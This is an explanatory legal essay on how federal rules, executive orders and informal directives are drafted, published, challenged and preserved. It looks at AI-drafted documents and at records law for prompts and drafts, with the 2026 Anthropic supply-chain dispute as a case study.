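An agency must follow the regulations in the eCFR's *Preparation and Transmittal of Documents Generally* and the more detailed instructions in the Office of the Federal Register's *Document Drafting Handbook* (2018), last revised in June 2025. Its document opens with the names of the department and agency, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations it would change, and any docket number. A preamble follows, with seven captions in a fixed order. Under "Summary" the agency explains in one paragraph, in language a non-expert can understand, what it is doing and why. Under "For further information contact" it gives an employee's name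 and telephone number, a requirement that dates from a 1976 presidential memorandum. The preamble ends with the long explanation of the rule.

Each section of the regulation also needs an authority citation. Under the eCFR's *Citations of Authority*, the citation must include the statute and any delegations that connect it to the issuing agency. If Congress gave the power to the transportation secretary and she delegated it to the agency, the citation should show both steps. The agency is responsible for the citation's accuracy, so it would be at fault for citing an invented statute.

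A federal employee with authority to act for the agency must sign the document, so an AI system could not qualify as the signatory. The agency chooses who signs, but the signatory's title must relate to that authority, and the Office of the Federal Register can reject a document if it doesn't. A deputy who signs in the director's absence must use his own name and title, because the office refuses documents that one person has signed as another. The office does accept autopens, including digital autopens.

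These rules would have made the humanities terminations harder to carry out in this form. The Federal Register doesn't accept letters as rules or notices, and typing "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom of a document would not have been enough. Justin Fox would have needed McDonald's digital signature, or an official willing to sign under their own name. But if McDonald had let DOGE use his digital autopen, the Office of the Federal Register could not have known who made the decision.

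An official can also have someone else sign. The Office of the Federal Register's *Agency FAQs for OFR* offers sample wording in which the official delegates her signature "having reviewed and approved this document." With such a statement, even an administrative assistant can sign. This is the closest the process comes to a declaration that the responsible official has looked at the text, and it appears only when someone else signs for her.

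An employee then uploads the file, and the Office of the Federal Register typically publishes it within three business days. Contractors can write documents but can't have accounts to upload them. The office directs contractors with questions to the agency they work for.

### The legal effects of publication

The Federal Register Act requires publication of proclamations and executive orders unless they lack general legal effect or bind only federal agencies and their employees. Any order that prescribes a penalty counts as having general effect. The order on pipeline permits would instruct only agencies, so the President would not have to publish it, though presidents usually do publish such orders. The APA also requires publication of regulations, notices of proposed rules and descriptions of how agencies are organized. Many memoranda and letters never appear in the Register.

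The first effect of the process is notice. Once the office has filed a document and made it available for public inspection, shortly before publication, the law treats the people it affects as knowing its contents. The Administrative Conference's *Federal Register Act* cites a 2022 appeals court decision for this. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court applied the principle to an Idaho farmer whose local insurance committee had assured him that a federal program covered his wheat. He lost because a regulation in the Federal Register excluded it, although he had never seen that regulation. If the valve rule comes out with 18 days in it, operators have to comply even if neither they nor the agency head has read it.

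Under the U.S. Code's *Filing document as constructive notice*, publication also creates four presumptions, which a challenger can rebut with evidence. Courts presume that an agency duly issued the document, that the office filed it at the time stated, that the printed copy is accurate, and that everyone followed the act's requirements. None of these presumptions covers whether the text is correct or its reasons are sound, but the first makes it a little harder to argue that no official really decided on the rule.

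Under section 552(a)(1) of title 5, an agency can't use a rule against someone if it should have published the rule in the Federal Register and didn't, unless that person actually knew about the rule in time. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which had denied benefits under a limit it kept in an internal manual.

If an agency's model rejects permit applications by applying a standard in its prompt, applicants could argue that the prompt is an unpublished rule. They would have a good argument if the prompt set a new condition and a weak one if it only repeated the regulation. No court seems to have considered this.

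### What nobody has to disclose

Neither route requires anyone to name the drafter, list the tools used, or certify that the signatory read the text. The eCFR's *General* provisions for codified documents include a regulation headed "Drafting", but it concerns only the form of the text. Agencies can be stricter with the people they regulate. When a company files a document with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, someone must sign it, and under the eCFR's *Subscription and verification* the signature certifies that the signer has read the filing. The official who signs the commission's own rules makes no such statement to the Federal Register.

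The office also requires agencies to delete comments, tracked changes, hidden data and embedded links from a Word file before uploading it. The reasons are technical, but the rule removes some of the evidence of AI use, because traces of a model's work would likely survive in these parts of the file. Reporters connected the "Make America Healthy Again" report to OpenAI through a tag in its links. Such a tag could remain in a web address typed out in an endnote, but it would be deleted along with an embedded link.

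Some of the existing fields do help people trace responsibility for a regulation.

| Field | What a reader can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature block | Which official issued the rule, and in what position | Whether she read it |
| "Agency" caption | Sometimes the program office behind the rule, even if it didn't sign | Who in that office did the work |
| Contact person | An employee who can answer questions | Whether that person wrote any of it |
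| Authority citation | The statute and delegations the agency relies on | Whether an official or a model chose the policy |
| Docket number | The agency's file on the rulemaking | Who or what wrote the documents in the file |

The contact person is probably the most useful of these, because a reporter or a regulated company can call and ask how the agency wrote the rule, though the contact person doesn't have to answer. An executive order has no contact person.

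Dooling posted an article on this problem in September 2026, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-written text can go undetected. Someone who wanted to sue over improper use of AI would not know which rule to challenge. The Department of Veterans Affairs rule mentioned earlier came closer to an acknowledgment than most, but the department would not explain what it had done.

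The Office of the Federal Register doesn't appear to have issued anything on AI-drafted documents. The regulations that govern its work were last amended on December 29, 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The changes listed on the web page for the office's *Document Drafting Handbook* cover topics such as digital signatures, footnotes and ending the use of floppy disks.

The parent agency of the Office of the Federal Register, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), has addressed agencies' use of AI only in terms of which materials they must keep. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists writing a first draft among the common federal uses of AI. NARA (2025) includes human review of all AI output among the safeguards for its own staff. The office has no equivalent safeguard for the agencies whose documents it prints.

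Without a new statute, a committee of three officials, including the Archivist, could require agencies to include a statement about AI use in the documents they submit. In the *Federal Register Modernization Act of 2024* (2025), Congress confirmed that this committee can regulate the form of those documents, with the President's approval.

### Who might catch the error

The comment period would be the best chance to catch the 18-day deadline, if the number was already in the proposed rule. Pipeline operators would notice it at once because meeting it would cost them a lot of money. Commenters are less likely to notice an error that hurts people without lawyers, such as a missing protection for tenants. Commenters also can't help if the model changes the number while drafting the final rule.

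OIRA might also catch the error. ProPublica reported that an AI-drafted rule at the Transportation Department was supposed to go to OIRA next. An economist could notice that the cost estimate assumed 180 days, but if the same model had written the estimate, both documents might contain the error.

The Office of the Federal Register would almost certainly not catch an error such as a wrong deadline in a rule, because its staff check whether the captions are in order and whether the signature matches the name. Even the notice that Gemini produced in the department's demonstration, which reportedly had no binding text, might have qualified for printing, because an agency may publish a proposed rule that only describes the subjects and issues involved.

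An executive order has no comment period. OMB circulates the draft, so other agencies can object, and the Justice Department's lawyers would probably find an invented statute. They would be more likely to miss a wrong factual claim, since they review for form and legality.

The last opportunity to catch a mistake before publication is public inspection, which lasts about a day for most documents. In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) filed a request for information that had 249 views at that stage. An interested trade association might find a mistake in that time, but the agency would have only hours to act on it.

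### Correcting a mistake

An agency that finds the error during public inspection can send a letter asking the Office of the Federal Register to withdraw the document. Under the deadlines in the *OFR Handbooks*, the letter has to arrive by noon on the day before publication to guarantee that the office can stop it. The office keeps both the letter and the original document.

This may not settle the matter, because of *Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* (2022), an appeals court decision that the Administrative Conference cites. The department had filed a final rule against injuring show horses to exaggerate their gait, and a new administration withdrew it before it appeared in print. The D.C. Circuit held that the department should have taken public comments before withdrawing it, since the rule had already been available for public inspection. An agency could probably justify skipping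 comments to fix an obvious slip, but perhaps not to abandon a whole AI-drafted rule.

The procedure for correcting a published document depends on who made the error. The office corrects its own printing errors if the agency reports them within three months. The agency must publish corrections of its own errors, with no deadline. The office clarified in a handbook revision that agencies must correct any document their liaison officer has approved, "regardless of who introduced the error." An agency therefore has to correct a mistake in such a document itself, even if a model made it.

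The valve deadline could be harder to fix than a typing error. If the deadline were 180 days in the preamble and 18 in the regulation, a short correction would probably be enough. But if a model wrote both, the preamble might well include a justification for 18 days, perhaps a persuasive one. Changing the deadline would then change a policy the agency had explained to the public, and the agency might have to propose the change and take comments again. The office warns agencies about this possibility but doesn't give advice on it. Until the agency acts, the 18-day deadline remains law, though inspectors could decide not to enforce it.

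If a rule's preamble cites an invented study, the agency can publish a correction deleting the reference. But if the rule depended on that study, the deletion removes part of its justification, and under *Chenery* the government's lawyers can't supply a replacement in court.

A President can correct an executive order by signing another one. Executive Order 11030, which tells the government to check its drafts for clerical errors, has been corrected this way. In 2014, according to JURIST's *Amendments to Executive Orders 11030, 13653, and 13673*, the President changed "inches" to "inch" in its provision on margins. The word was right in the 1987 text, so the mistake probably came in with a 2006 amendment and stood for eight years.

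## Informal executive action: directives outside the usual procedures

The Federal Register's rules cover only the documents that officials send there. An official who wants to act quickly can give much the same instruction in a memorandum, a letter, an email, a social media post or a phone call. This is informal executive action: directing policy outside the procedures for executive orders and regulations. Most of it is routine, because no agency could function if it had to publish every instruction. It becomes a problem when an informal instruction has the same effect as a formal one.

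### What each form leaves out

| Form | Legal review | Where the public can read it | Who appears to have issued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum | Customary | In the Federal Register, if the President finds that it has general applicability and legal effect | The President |
| Agency guidance | Depends on the agency | Often only on the agency's website | Usually a named official |
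| Letter | Depends on the agency | Nowhere, unless the sender or recipient releases it | The official who signed it |
| Email | Rare | Nowhere, unless somebody leaks or requests it | The sender, or just an office account |
| Social media post | Not required | Online, until somebody deletes it | The account's owner |
| Oral instruction | Not required | Nowhere | Whoever the listener names |

None of these forms normally involves public comment. An agency must give reasons for a final decision no matter how it announces the decision, but a post or a two-paragraph letter rarely contains many.

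Informal directives can still have large effects. The 2012 memo that created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals never appeared in the Federal Register, according to the Cato Institute, though it affected hundreds of thousands of people. White mentions a letter by President Franklin Roosevelt that the Justice Department treated as having the force of law.

A directive sent by email can leave recipients unsure who issued it. In February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed federal employees from an account labeled "HR" and asked each of them to list about five things they had done that week. The email had no signature and mentioned no penalty. Elon Musk, then the public face of DOGE, wrote on X that failure to reply would be taken as a resignation. Several agencies told their staff not to answer, and two days after the email OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary.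 Until then, employees who wanted to know whether they could lose their jobs for not replying had to weigh an unsigned email against a post by someone who was not their boss.

Speeches are another way around the usual process. The law professor Katherine Shaw (2017), in *Beyond the Bully Pulpit*, quotes a former White House chief of staff who found that often "the fact of scheduling the speech drives policy," because the President and his advisers must then decide something by that date. Shaw adds that shrewd officials sometimes get a line into a speech so that the rest of the executive branch has to follow it, which makes drafting the line close to making the decision.

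### The evidence on memoranda

Political scientists have mostly studied executive orders, partly because the orders are numbered and easy to count. In 2014 Kenneth Lowande found that many presidential memoranda were indistinguishable from executive orders, and suggested that presidents might choose memoranda because they attract less attention. Benn has since collected relevant data.

She drew a sample of 4,036 presidential documents from 1936 to 2021, about a fifth of those in an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Well over half, including holiday proclamations and private letters, were unusable, which left 1,641 executive orders, proclamations and memoranda. She and her assistants scored each from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Delegation" measures how much the President told an agency to do, from nothing to making national policy, and "discretion" measures how free the agency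 was to choose the policy. A memorandum in which President Clinton told agencies to write rules on classified research with human subjects scored high on delegation, because it called for regulations, but low on discretion, because he specified what should be in them.

The number of documents that scored 3 or 4 on both scales grew over the period, but only because presidents issued more directives of every kind. The share of such documents rose among executive orders and fell among memoranda. So up to 2021, presidents were not moving their broadest assignments into memoranda, which are less visible, and may have been moving them into executive orders instead.

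This is only partly reassuring, because Benn measured how much latitude agencies received, not how important each order was. A President can order something drastic in one sentence and leave agencies nothing to decide. The data also leave out oral instructions and letters by agency officials, and they end before the second Trump administration.

### When a court can review an informal directive

A court's power to review a directive depends much less on its form than on who issued it and whether it settles anything.

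After the 1990 census, Massachusetts lost a House seat to Washington State because the Commerce Department had counted federal employees abroad, mostly soldiers, in their home states. Massachusetts argued that this was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the commerce secretary's report was not a final action, because the President could still have changed the figures before sending them to Congress. The President's report to Congress was final, but the Court held that he was not an "agency" under the APA. The act exempts Congress and the courts but doesn't mention the President, and the justices would not apply it to him without a clear statement from Congress.

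When the President takes the last step in a decision himself, nobody can challenge it as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but people can still bring other claims against the officials who carry it out.

*Reviewing Presidential Orders* (Manheim and Watts, 2019) describes how, for decades, opponents of presidential directives waited for an agency to act and then sued the agency. When President Obama told the Labor Department in a 2014 memorandum to update the rules on overtime pay, opponents sued over the resulting regulation, not the memorandum. In 2017 opponents stopped waiting for agencies to act. A week after President Trump ordered agencies to repeal two regulations for each new one, a group sued and named him as a defendant.

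Manheim and Watts separate instructions that change people's legal rights from instructions that only tell officials what to do. In 1934 Roosevelt made it a crime to sell arms to Bolivia or Paraguay, and prosecutors charged a company with breaking the ban. Obama's overtime memorandum gave workers no rights. But the President can fire many officials, so they obey instructions of that kind too. Manheim and Watts found few precedents on either kind and propose that judges work out a consistent approach, borrowing from the law on agencies where it fits.

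The gap has since become more important. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *On Direct Exercises of Presidential Power*, a commentary on the second Trump administration, contrasts the old practice, in which presidents ordered agencies to act, with Trump's direct commands, such as tariffs on goods from nearly 100 countries and the cancellation of security details for former officials. Under *Franklin*, an agency head who expects a court to reject her reasons also has a motive to have the President announce the decision.

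Agency directives are easier to challenge, but only once they are final. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Guidance usually fails this test because it is not supposed to be binding, so courts ask whether it is binding in practice. In 2014 the secretary of homeland security signed a memo offering protection from deportation to millions of undocumented parents. The department said officials would decide each case individually. A Texas judge found that the memo in effect gave people a right to stay and imposed obligations on the department, so it was final and probably needed the full rulemaking procedure. An appeals court agreed, the Supreme Court split evenly, and the program never started. Some news outlets wrongly reported that President Obama had created it by executive order.

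Courts can strike down a document even if the agency calls it guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down a document on pollution monitoring whose last paragraph said that it was not final and created no rights. The judges dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate because the rest of the document was written as orders. In February 2025, the Education Department sent schools a letter warning that they could lose federal money over many race-conscious programs. The department described the letter as a reminder of existing law, but a federal judge in Maryland set it aside that August, partly because the department had created new obligations without following the procedure for regulations.

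Shaw argues that courts should usually give a President's spoken words no legal effect, because most speeches are meant to persuade and nobody vets them like legal documents. She makes exceptions for speech in which the President clearly means to act in law, speech on foreign affairs, and cases that depend on the government's purpose. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to apply the last exception. In the 2018 travel ban case, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, the majority largely set aside Trump's statements about Muslims, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on them in dissent. Shaw wrote about speeches, but a post that begins "I am directing" would seem to fall within her first exception.

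### Two posts about Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth each issued a directive by social media post. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to drop two restrictions from its contract terms with the Defense Department (the administration calls it the Department of War). The restrictions barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier having a veto over military operations.

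*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reproduces the posts by Trump and Hegseth. At 3:47 p.m., Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

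Each man announced his own decision, so it is clear who made them. But the order of events was unusual. The statute Hegseth used, section 3252 of title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems only after he has consulted officials, found in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explained this to Congress. Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday. The next Monday Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo justifying it, and on Tuesday Hegseth signed the formal designation. Under the department's regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

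Michael is the named author of the memo. It isn't clear who drafted the posts, and nothing suggests that AI had any part in them.

The posts were public immediately, but Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued. Agencies acted on the posts without waiting for anything more formal. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, and the personnel agency cut off Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use the model.

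Anthropic could sue because both men had named it. It sued the agencies and not the President, so Lin could block officials from carrying out Trump's post without ordering him to do anything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to tell agencies which software to use.

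Hegseth's ban on contractors raised the question of whether a post can be a final agency action. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, argued that the post "does not impose obligations on contractors," according to Courthouse News. When Lin asked whether the ban had "no legal effect at all," he answered "Correct," as Law & Crime reported. Lin held that it was final anyway, because the head of the department had issued it in definite terms and never withdrawn it, and the department could enforce it quietly by not renewing a contractor's deals. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban, so Lin ruled against it.

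Lin found that eight civilian agencies that had followed Trump's post, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, and that the orders were unlawful. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had also taken steps to comply, but the records didn't show a final decision, so they won on that claim. The wording of an internal email can therefore determine whether a court will review what an agency did.

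The posts were also evidence against the government. Lin inferred its motive partly from Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance" and Trump's about a "woke company." Shaw thinks courts may use a President's words this way when purpose matters.

Lin's ruling of August 27 does not settle the dispute over Anthropic. Roger Parloff, who covered the case for Lawfare, explains that Hegseth had made a similar designation under another statute, section 4713 of title 41, and that Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. On September 25 that court upheld the designation over one dissent, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The technology trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what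 counts as a risk. A higher court might also view the department's reasons under section 3252 more favorably than Lin did.

### What cheap drafting changes

Drafting time has rarely limited how many directives a President issues, though AI drafting could still increase the number. Franklin Roosevelt issued 3,721 executive orders, about 307 a year, according to the Cato Institute. A social media post takes minutes to write with or without a model. AI drafting should matter most when an agency wants a long text or thousands of different ones. DOGE sent more than 1,200 humanities grantees nearly the same letter in one night. With a model, it could have sent each grantee a letter discussing their own project, with little extra work.

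There is good evidence that some officials want volume, such as the Transportation Department's talk of "flooding the zone," but none yet that AI has increased the number of memoranda, guidance documents or letters. The surge of executive orders in 2025 has another explanation, since Stephen Miller's group had spent years preparing for it. Extending Benn's data past 2021 could show a rise, but not what caused it.

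The more serious risk is a directive that looks as though it went through a formal process but didn't. In the Anthropic case, the thin record helped the company. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no discussion of any, and Hegseth had sent identical notices to six congressional committees. Lin concluded that the department had probably written its reasons to fit a decision it had already made. A department with a capable AI model could have written a long document within days that considered several alternatives and gave a plausible reason for rejecting each. A judge would then have found it harder to infer that nobody had considered them.

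This is conjecture, but it assumes little, since officials already write findings after they have decided. The dates would still count against them, because forty pages written in a weekend would look suspicious, at least until judges got used to it. Hegseth's post would also have remained as evidence. But an official who had a model turn his angry first draft into neutral prose would leave less evidence of his motive.

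Courts look past appearances, but most people who receive a directive never go to court. After Hegseth's post, law firms warned clients that they might do best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than a hundred of its business customers contacted the company with worries. They were reacting to a sentence that the government later said had no legal effect, which is evidence that informal directives change behavior whatever their legal force. Polish might make such directives more effective, though this is only a guess. A small school district would probably find a ten-page letter full of citations harder to dismiss than a post, although it could use its own AI model to check the citations.

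Attribution was difficult before anyone used AI, as the unsigned personnel email and the misreported immigration memo show. In the humanities case, the grantees needed emails and sworn testimony to establish who had made the decisions. A model would make this harder if it replaced the staff member who would have drafted the letter, because lawyers can question a staff member about who asked for it and what she was told. There is no documented case of AI drafting preventing anyone from finding out who was behind an informal directive, though such a case would be hard to notice.

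Reporters and officials sometimes guess who wrote a memo or post from its phrasing, but this is less reliable now that a model can imitate a cabinet secretary's phrasing from a few samples. An aide with the password to the secretary's social media account could issue an instruction that sounds like her, without the authorized signature that the Office of the Federal Register would require.

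## Which drafts, prompts and outputs must be kept, and who can see them

A signature or an official account shows who issued a directive, but an outsider needs the earlier drafts, the prompts, or the software's session log to find out who or what wrote it. Whether these still exist depends mainly on the Federal Records Act of 1950, which covers agencies, and the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers the White House. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the rules of litigation determine who can read the records that survive.

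### What counts as a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records that adequately document their policies, decisions and transactions. A federal record is recorded information, in any format, that an agency made or received under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have good reason to, as evidence of what the government did or because the information is useful. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives (NARA) has approved, but employees can delete a non-record at any time.

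Almost anything an official types into a chatbot at work concerns public business, so the second test is usually the one that matters. On August 21, 2026, NARA sent agencies guidance on how to apply it, under a cover memo from William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer. Using an AI system does not by itself create a federal record. The answer depends on what people do with the material afterward:

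- whether the agency used it in official business
- whether the agency relied on it in making a decision
- whether anyone circulated it
- whether it became part of the agency's own systems
- whether the agency controlled it
- whether the agency has to keep it for business or legal reasons

NARA also gives examples of likely records and likely non-records.

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
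|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for more than the employee's convenience | Kept only to jog the employee's memory |
| Output | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Research results that nobody acts on |
| Meeting summary | Circulated, or serving as the official account | Notes for the user alone |
| Log of prompts and answers | Captured by the agency and used, for example in an investigation | Merely sitting in the AI system |
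| Software | Written for the agency, or a commercial product it has significantly modified | An ordinary commercial product such as Gemini |
| Training data | Copies of agency records | Purchased data that has to go back to the seller |

NARA's entry on commercial software covers the programs themselves, such as ChatGPT, and a particular use of one can still produce a record. The entry is easy to misread, and Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reports that "uses" of such programs probably aren't records.

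By these standards, DOGE's prompt for SweetREX is probably a record at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, because DOGE wrote it for official use and the department's reviewers relied on the results. The version of Gemini that ran the prompt is not a record, so the act does not require anyone to keep a copy. Once Google retires that version, even a researcher with the full prompt could not rerun it and get comparable answers.

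Agencies need to keep many AI records only briefly. A transitory record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations, and the agency can destroy it when it has served its purpose. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later one exists. Other records follow the schedule for their type of document. NARA calls the use of AI "secondary", so an email that a model wrote is subject to the rules for email.

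### The pipeline order as a records problem

In the earlier example of the emergency order on corroded pipes, a model added a requirement to replace certain valves within 30 days. The staff lawyer types three prompts into the agency's chat system and pastes the result into a file on the agency's network. She edits it alone and overlooks the paragraph on valves. She then emails this second version to two engineers, one of whom corrects a pressure figure, and the agency head signs the order.

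| Material | Probable status | When the agency may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| The three prompts | Not records if they stay in the chat window | At any time |
| The model's draft, saved on the network | Disputable | Immediately if a non-record, or once the second version exists if an intermediary record |
| The lawyer's edits before anyone else saw them | Not a record | At any time |
| The second version, with the engineer's correction | Record | After the order is final if nothing in it adds to the agency's account of its decision, otherwise with the order's file |
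| The emails | Records | Under the email schedule, commonly after seven years for ordinary staff |
| The signed order | Record | Under the schedule for the agency's orders |
| The lawyer's own chat history | Personal file, if she keeps it only for reference | At any time |
| The agency's log of all staff use of AI | Not a record unless the agency captures it for official use | Whenever the agency's settings delete it |
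| The AI company's copy | Not "received" by the agency unless somebody downloads it | When the contract or the company's own policy allows |

The model's draft is the hardest item to classify. The lawyer saved it in an agency system and used it for official business, which puts it on NARA's list of likely records. But it is also a preliminary draft that she showed to nobody, and NARA counts some of those as non-records. The guidance gives two scenarios, one about an employee who abandons her AI research and the other about an agency that uses a log to investigate misconduct, but neither covers a first draft.

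The classification may not matter much in practice, because on either reading the lawyer can usually delete the model's draft the same afternoon. That draft is the best evidence that the model wrote the paragraph on valves, which looks like the lawyer's own work in the version she circulated.

NARA's schedule for intermediary records, however, doesn't cover material that an agency needs as evidence of its decision-making. If the model chose the 30 days and no official considered the number, the first draft is arguably the only evidence of how the agency arrived at it, and the lawyer should keep it. But she would have to notice that the model had made a policy choice, and in this example she didn't.

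The agency also has to stop deleting records once it receives a FOIA request for them or expects a lawsuit. Pipeline operators would probably sue within weeks of the order, but by then the agency could have deleted the prompts and the first draft without breaking any rule.

### Objections to the guidance

Much more of this history would survive if a person had written the draft. If the lawyer had emailed a junior colleague to ask for a strict order on corroded pipes, and the colleague had sent back a draft, both messages would be records because one employee sent them to another. When she asks a model instead, her request is a prompt that nobody else has seen, and the reply is an uncirculated draft. Replacing the colleague with software removes the paper trail, even though the lawyer did no more of the writing.

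NARA could answer that a model is more like a word processor than a colleague. Agencies have never had to keep every sentence an employee crossed out, and under the traditional rule a preliminary draft matters mainly if it reached other people. The comparison works well when the lawyer uses a model to shorten her own sentences. It is weaker when the model produces the whole text, because nobody can later explain why the paragraph on valves is there, as a lawyer who had written every word could.

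NARA's guidance also gives agencies the main responsibility for deciding what is a record. NARA notes that some AI products let users switch the log on or off, so one department might have a full history of its drafting while another has none. It says that no single solution fits every agency, and that an agency should treat material it needs for legal or business reasons as a record, even if its existing policies don't mention it. For example, it suggests that an agency may decide to keep the prompts it used to search for documents under FOIA, since it might have to describe the search to a court. An agency that expects lawsuits over its rules could keep drafting prompts for much the same reason.

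NARA also says agencies' records policies should document how the agency formed its basic policies, allow proper scrutiny by Congress, and protect the rights of people whom the government's actions affect, such as an operator who has to replace valves in 30 days. Those aims are hard to reconcile with routine deletion. On its strongest reading, the guidance requires agencies to keep any prompt that shaped policy, but an employee in a hurry would more likely remember that uncirculated drafts don't count as records.

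Enforcement is weak. If an agency unlawfully destroys records and its head does nothing, the Archivist, who runs NARA, can notify Congress or ask the Attorney General to act, but can't sue. Private groups have had some success in forcing officials to make that request, but it comes too late if the file no longer exists.

### The Presidential Records Act

Presidents owned their papers until the 1970s. After resigning in 1974, Richard Nixon made an agreement with the government that would have let him take more than 40 million pages and his Oval Office tapes to California and eventually have the tapes destroyed. Congress passed a law to take possession of the papers and tapes, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made later presidents' records public property from the start.

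The Presidential Records Act covers material that the President, the Vice President and their staffs create or receive in carrying out official duties. It excludes purely private papers but, unlike the Federal Records Act, doesn't require that a record be worth preserving. A White House lawyer's prompt asking an AI system for an executive order therefore seems to be a presidential record even if nobody else sees it. NARA's August 2026 guidance doesn't apply to the White House.

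A sitting President can dispose of records that no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value. He must first get the Archivist's written views. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be especially interested, the President must wait at least 60 days after Congress hears of the plan, which gives it time to object. The President decides whether a record still has value, and courts won't review that decision.

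The public usually cannot request a President's records until five years after he leaves office. He can restrict some categories for up to twelve years, including confidential advice, which would cover many draft orders. If a White House lawyer drafted an order with AI in 2026, the public could not request the drafts before January 2034 and might have to wait until January 2041. Congressional committees, courts and later presidents can sometimes get records from the National Archives sooner.

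### OLC's opinion and the injunction

On April 1, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that the whole Presidential Records Act is invalid. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) argues that Congress had no power to pass the act and that the act strengthens Congress at the expense of an independent executive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), OLC took two centuries of private ownership as a sign that Congress had no power over presidents' papers. It rejected each power it considered as a basis for the act, such as overseeing the executive and spending money. It also argued that the Supreme Court's 1977 decision concerned a narrower law passed in extraordinary circumstances, and was wrong anyway.

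In a complaint filed with a watchdog group, Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleged that the White House had decided the act was unconstitutional before asking OLC for an opinion saying so. The day after the opinion, White House Counsel David Warrington sent staff new guidance telling them to preserve work materials but not every text message.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and does not usually take sides, found several weaknesses in OLC's argument. OLC had not addressed the constitutional clause that lets Congress regulate federal property, which may be the strongest basis for the act. The act also gives Congress no right to see a sitting President's records. And if one provision were unconstitutional, the rest could stand, because Congress provided for that in the act. Former OLC lawyers reacted more sharply. Just Security's *The Presidential Records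 Act is Constitutional* notes that almost no scholar had previously questioned the act, and Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, calls OLC's claim extraordinary.

Historians and watchdog groups sued, and on May 20, 2026, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues (*American Historical Association v. Trump*). He found the act probably constitutional. He reasoned that what government employees write in their official work belongs to the government, so Congress can regulate it as property, and that Congress can also pass laws on how the executive branch operates. The government argued that keeping records burdened the White House and discouraged frank advice. Bates answered that it had offered no evidence of the burden, that every President had complied for almost 50 years, including Trump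 in his first term, and that OLC had told Congress in 1978 that the bill raised no substantial separation-of-powers problem.

Bates found three gaps between Warrington's guidance and the act. The guidance didn't cover records that the President and Vice President create themselves, and the government conceded that the systems that save staff records would not automatically preserve what Trump writes on a personal device. The guidance also had no procedure for consulting the Archivist before destroying records. Finally, it required staff to keep a text message only if the message was the sole record of a decision or contained unique information, while encouraging them to copy any unique information into an email or memo. Bates thought almost no text messages would survive under that rule.

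His objection to the rule on texts would apply to much of what agencies may lawfully do with drafts. An agency can destroy an intermediary record once a later document has replaced it, on the theory that the later document contains everything that matters. But anyone who wants to know how a text changed needs both versions. NARA has approved destroying intermediary records, however, whereas Congress required White House staff to preserve messages from private accounts, with no exception for duplicates.

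The injunction took effect on May 26. It binds the White House Office, the National Security Council and the U.S. DOGE Service, among others, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). It doesn't bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally, because courts generally avoid ordering a President to do his job in a particular way. But an aide who receives a record from Trump has to keep it. Bates also left out NARA and the Justice Department, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that either was harming them. On May 29 the administration told Bates it was complying, as Foretek (2026) reported in *White House Says It's Following Presidential Records Law*.

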